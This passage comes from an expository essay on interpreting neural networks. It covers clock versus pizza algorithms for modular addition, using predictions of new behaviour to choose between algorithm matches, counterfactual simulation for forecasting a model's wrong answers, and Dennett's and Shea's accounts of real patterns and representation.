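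cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

and does the same for the sine. A possible answer c then scores cos(w(a + b − c)). *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that use a different method, the *pizza* algorithm. They average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle in the direction w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. Doubling the angle removes that ambiguity, since opposite directions become the same after doubling. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

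|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the dispute testable. At frequency 1, the factor is 0.99 for 30 + 26 but only 0.01 for 56 + 0, although both sums are 56. A clock network should score the correct answer equally strongly in both cases, while a pizza network gets almost no signal from that circle for 56 + 0 and must rely on its other circles. This difference appears in the strength of the outputs, so renaming the internal states can't remove it. The pizza algorithm may also be easier for a network to learn, since it needs only absolute values, which common units compute easily, whereas the clock needs multiplication. The evidence for the doubling step was originally less direct. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes*, researchers established it by listing that part of the network's outputs for every input, without explaining how the units produced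 them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. In one example, a pizza network that adds modulo 59 has a neuron of frequency 15. Adding 4 to a number moves its point around the circle by 60/59 of a turn, almost exactly back to where it started. A neuron that responds strongly to one number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Each further step of 4 shifts the point slightly, so the group has no sharp boundary. The paper calls these groups approximate cosets, because 59 is prime and they could be exact remainder classes, like the blocks that split the counter modulo 6, only if 4 divided it. The paper says the network combines several of them in an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible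 to recover a number from 0 to 5 from its remainders modulo 2 and 3.

On this account, the circles are blurred versions of component counters, which would explain why they look like parts even though no exact division exists. Both sides could be right, since networks can share the approximate groups and still differ in how they combine a and b. But a description that covers both algorithms may be so abstract that it fits any network that adds correctly. Networks that have memorised all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would be a good control. If they had the same approximate groups, the groups would be weak evidence of the method a network had learned.

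## Whether predicting new behaviour can decide the matter

A description that fits every network that can add can't help predict how a particular network will behave when the task changes. Geiger and colleagues propose using such predictions to decide which matches between networks and algorithms are explanatory. They argue that researchers rarely want to explain a fixed list of answers. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know how further training would change it, and most tasks, such as summarising a text, have no complete list of cases. On this view, a match is explanatory if it still holds for inputs, tasks and training that were not used to find it.

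### From faces to arrows

Geiger and colleagues use the example of the child who compares shapes and faces and then sees arrows in place of the faces. If she follows the B circuit's algorithm, with B1 for the shapes and B2 for the faces, she should succeed as long as she can tell up from down. If she failed, they would conclude that the first test hadn't measured a general ability, and that B2 stands at best for sameness within a limited range of items.

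Success with arrows would be evidence against a memorised list, but not for the B circuit over the D circuit, which works out its final answer from all four items at once. A child who coded "up" and "down" the way she codes smiles and frowns would get the right answer with either circuit.

More teaching might show whether a child follows the B circuit or the D circuit. Suppose a teacher changes the rule so that the second pair counts as alike when its items differ, and demonstrates this only with matching shapes. A child who follows the B circuit could learn the new rule by changing how she computes B2, and she would then also apply it when the shapes differ. If a child follows the D circuit and learns the answer to each combination separately, the lessons won't affect her answers for differing shapes. But the child who follows the B circuit could instead change her final comparison, and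 then her answers for differing shapes wouldn't change either. Geiger and colleagues accept that predictions about further learning generally need some account of how the system learns.

The choice of algorithm also determines what counts as a mistake. A network might follow the B circuit except that it treats one pair of different faces as alike. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, but under that description the network never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the B circuit may still explain more, because it is simpler and simple algorithms may predict better in general. If the larger system tends to correct that answer, the B circuit also describes the behaviour the network is moving towards. An experimenter could check this by training the network on other faces and seeing whether the exception disappears.

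### New names and untrained models

An early test of the proposal used the flexible alignment maps that had matched an algorithm to untrained Pythia models. In the task of naming who is given something, these maps had worked on new sentences, but the names in those sentences also appeared in the maps' training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on a different set.

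Even the complex maps now failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model, the non-linear map still matched the algorithm perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. The paper's main text mentions only the failure on the random model, so readers might conclude that flexible maps never work on new names.

The two models probably differ in what their later layers can do. A trained model can turn "the person named second" into whichever name that is. Random layers have no general way of doing this, so the map has to learn a separate route to each name. The test therefore ruled out a match only with the model that couldn't do the task. It didn't compare rival algorithms or give any reason to prefer the linear map on the trained model.

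### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used matches to predict whether a model would answer correctly. They took algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed for five tasks and used linear maps to locate the algorithms' variables in the model, which was mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then altered the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, choosing alterations that made the model less accurate. For example, they replaced dollars with Turkish lira in a question about whether a price lies between two others.

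Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, involves copying a variable from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model has answered a new text by naming the person mentioned second. The experimenter copies the position variable from this run into a run on another text, about two other people, which the model answers correctly. If the variable produced the first answer, the model should now name whoever comes second in the other text. The experimenter repeats this with several such texts, and the score is the share of successes. A low score suggests that something other than the variable produced the original answer, so the experimenter predicts that the answer was wrong.

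The table compares this method with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, and with the model's confidence in the first tokens of its answer. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Inputs | Counterfactual simulation | Probe | Model's confidence |
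|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range | Familiar | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| Price within a range | Different currency format | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Name of the recipient | Familiar | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.935 |
| Name of the recipient | Names in another language | 0.997 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Multiple choice | Familiar | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.810 |
| Multiple choice | Distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.770 |

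The probe predicted best on familiar prices, but did little better than guessing when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten altered settings, and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. It was useful even for multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to abstract algebra. No known algorithm covers all these subjects, so Huang and colleagues used only the questions' shared format.

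These results are good evidence that the values a model uses predict its behaviour in new cases better than values that merely correlate with correct answers. But part of the advantage comes from the swapping, since an ordinary probe applied to the same located variables scored only 0.693 when the currency changed. Huang and colleagues compared causal variables with other kinds of feature, not with the variables of a rival algorithm, so they didn't test whether prediction can pick the right algorithm from several.

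Huang and colleagues found that variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy usually predicted correctness better, but this relation did not hold when that accuracy was close to 1. Some values in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues would therefore choose, from two matches with similar intervention accuracy, the one that better predicts correctness. This is sensible for catching errors, but as a test of structure it is biased towards late steps, since a network can really carry out the first step of an algorithm and then go wrong in the second.

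### After further training

Most research on predicting behaviour from activations concerns what a model is about to do. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that linear probes can estimate the likelihood of a given behaviour later in a model's response much better than always guessing the average. The work on probes reviewed in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) also concerns the current run. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) addresses the separate problem of predicting what unintended behaviour training will produce.

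*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses an idealised model that shows how features could help predict new behaviour. Each text has a hidden property h, which the network represents by a vector of d activations, φ_h. Vectors for different properties are at right angles, and each has squared length κd. A matrix W turns the vector into a score for each possible next token, and the scores are converted into probabilities. *Fine-tuning*, meaning further training on a narrower set of texts, changes only W.

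Let π_h be the share of fine-tuning texts with property h. Let p_h be the model's present probabilities for the next token after such texts, and q_h the frequencies in the fine-tuning data. One step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, with step size η, then changes the scores after every text with property h by

η κ d π_h (q_h − p_h).

For example, suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 1/2 each after texts with property h, and only the first token follows such texts in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning raises the first token's score and lowers the second's by the same amount for all texts with property h, including those absent from the fine-tuning data. Scores for texts with other properties don't change. Someone who knows which texts share a property can therefore predict which texts the training will affect.

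The calculation also gives a reason to prefer rotations when choosing which maps to allow, and the reason comes from how the network learns rather than from a researcher's taste for simplicity. How training on one text changes the scores for another depends on the inner product of their two vectors. Rotating the coordinates preserves inner products, but stretching them doesn't. Anyone who described the network in stretched coordinates and assumed the same learning rule would therefore predict the wrong changes, even though the description fitted all present behaviour.

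This reason is limited, because Adam, a common training method, scales the step for each weight separately, so even a rotation affects what it does, and because real fine-tuning also changes the features. The paper's title contrasts fast suppression of behaviour with slow drift in representations. If that is the usual pattern, predictions from fixed features should work best early in fine-tuning. A sceptic can add that the inner products between whole activation vectors are enough for the prediction, so there is no need to divide those vectors into features or name the features.

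### Where generalisation misleads

A map can work on new inputs because the map itself has learned the task. The maps for untrained Pythia models worked on new sentences, but not when the names were new too. The parasite features that linked a subject's gender to the number of its verb also worked on new pairs of sentences, since a simple false link can be as regular as a true one.

Counterfactual simulation is open to this objection too. In its basic form, it compares the result of each swap with the model's own answer to the new input. A map that solved the task by itself would score well, because its answers would differ from the model's only when the model was wrong. Huang and colleagues used rotations trained on familiar inputs, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A harder test would be to predict the particular wrong answer the model will give. A map that mat ​ched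 the model's own method should be able to do this, while one that solved the task independently would have no basis for the prediction. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained model, as in the test with new names.

Rejecting a mechanism because it works only in a narrow range is the opposite error. The bracket automaton with 51 states does count open brackets, though it fails at the fifty-first. A tollbooth that looks up each next code in an eight-row table does use the table. In both cases the correct description predicts where the device will fail, so the criterion should be whether the description still matches the device's behaviour on new inputs, not whether the device succeeds.

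*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives a method for finding the inputs for which a partial match holds. The method links two inputs if swaps between them give the results that the algorithm predicts, and uses these links to separate the inputs for which the match holds from the others. A classifier then predicts which group a new input belongs to. This prediction matters because a researcher who could draw the boundary after seeing the results could make almost any match hold somewhere. In the paper's example, a proposed variable had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78, and the failures came mostly from inputs where two conditions were both true and a simplification that worked elsewhere no longer held. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the related point that the conditions under which researchers learn a match from data affect how well it generalises.

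Rival matches may also predict equally well, as they did for the perceptrons trained on three pairs of items. Each item was a list of four numbers from a continuous range, so practically every item in the test data was new. The non-linear maps still matched both the "and" and the "or" algorithm, so testing on new items of the same kind couldn't reveal which algorithm the researchers had built in.

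Geiger and colleagues can reply that other evidence may break such a tie. They cite research suggesting that people and networks both tend to learn short, compressed solutions, which would favour the simpler of two algorithms. This doesn't help us choose between the "and" and "or" versions, which are about equally simple. Further training might help, if a change to one intermediate value spread to new inputs in a way we would predict from only one of the algorithms. Some ties don't need to be broken, such as the one in the two-switch counter, which A and B describe as well as A and Q do.

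### Dennett's patterns and Shea's representations

Daniel Dennett defended a close link between prediction and reality in *Real Patterns* (1991). On his account, a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing all of it, whether or not anyone has found such a description. The description may get some details wrong. One of his illustrations is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A *glider* is a group of five cells that are on, which reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but someone who recognises one can predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, if nothing gets in its way, without working out the state of any cell.

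By this standard, the program with eight entries is a real pattern in the table of 40,960 rows, but Putnam's map from a rock to a program isn't, because the map is at least as long as a list of the rock's states. Dennett also accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that both may be real. He would not need to choose between a simple map that fits one algorithm fairly well and a more complicated one that fits another better. A realist who wants to know which algorithm the network uses will find this too permissive.

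Nicholas Shea sets stricter conditions in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, an internal state represents something if it helps explain how the system performs its function, either by carrying information about that thing or because relations among such states mirror relations in the world. The function is an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied conditions and that a process such as learning or natural selection has stabilised. A direction in a language model that carries information about a subject's gender doesn't represent the verb's number if the model never uses it to choose the verb. Othello-GPT's directions for "mine" and "yours" come much closer to meeting Shea's conditions, since training stabilised the prediction of legal moves and editing those directions changes the predictions.

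Geiger and colleagues also cite Shea's 2007 argument that claims about representation are justified only when the supposed representations are central to how a network generalises. They find this sensible where the aim is to predict unseen cases of a broad task. In Shea's later theory, representation also depends partly on history. Suppose a network's random starting weights happened to be exactly the weights that training gave another network. Every prediction about one would hold for the other, and Dennett would find the same patterns in both. But on Shea's theory, the untrained network would at first represent nothing, because nothing would yet have stabilised what it does.

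### Evidence of structure or a definition of it

Realists treat successful prediction as evidence, though a wrong match can predict well for a while. A right match can also be useless for the predictions somebody wants, as when the early-layer values didn't help to catch errors. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) makes a similar distinction in brain research. It reports that language-model features help to predict brain activity in people following natural language, and counts this as evidence that the features are useful. It treats the claim that they correspond to a specific computation as a separate one that needs further controls.

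Someone who thinks prediction is all there is to structure can accept every control. If two tollbooths behave alike until a technician damages their circuits, the effects of damage are among the things to predict, and so are the effects of training. Any hidden difference that a realist can detect is also something to predict, so the realist has to say what "structure" adds beyond all these predictions.

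Suppose a network does its task well, but no account of how it works is shorter than the full list of its weights. By Dennett's standard, it would contain no real pattern above the level of the weights. A realist can answer that it would still have parts that affect one another in definite ways, even if describing them saves no effort. A defender of prediction will reply that the weights already describe those effects, so the only question left is whether to call some groups of weights parts.
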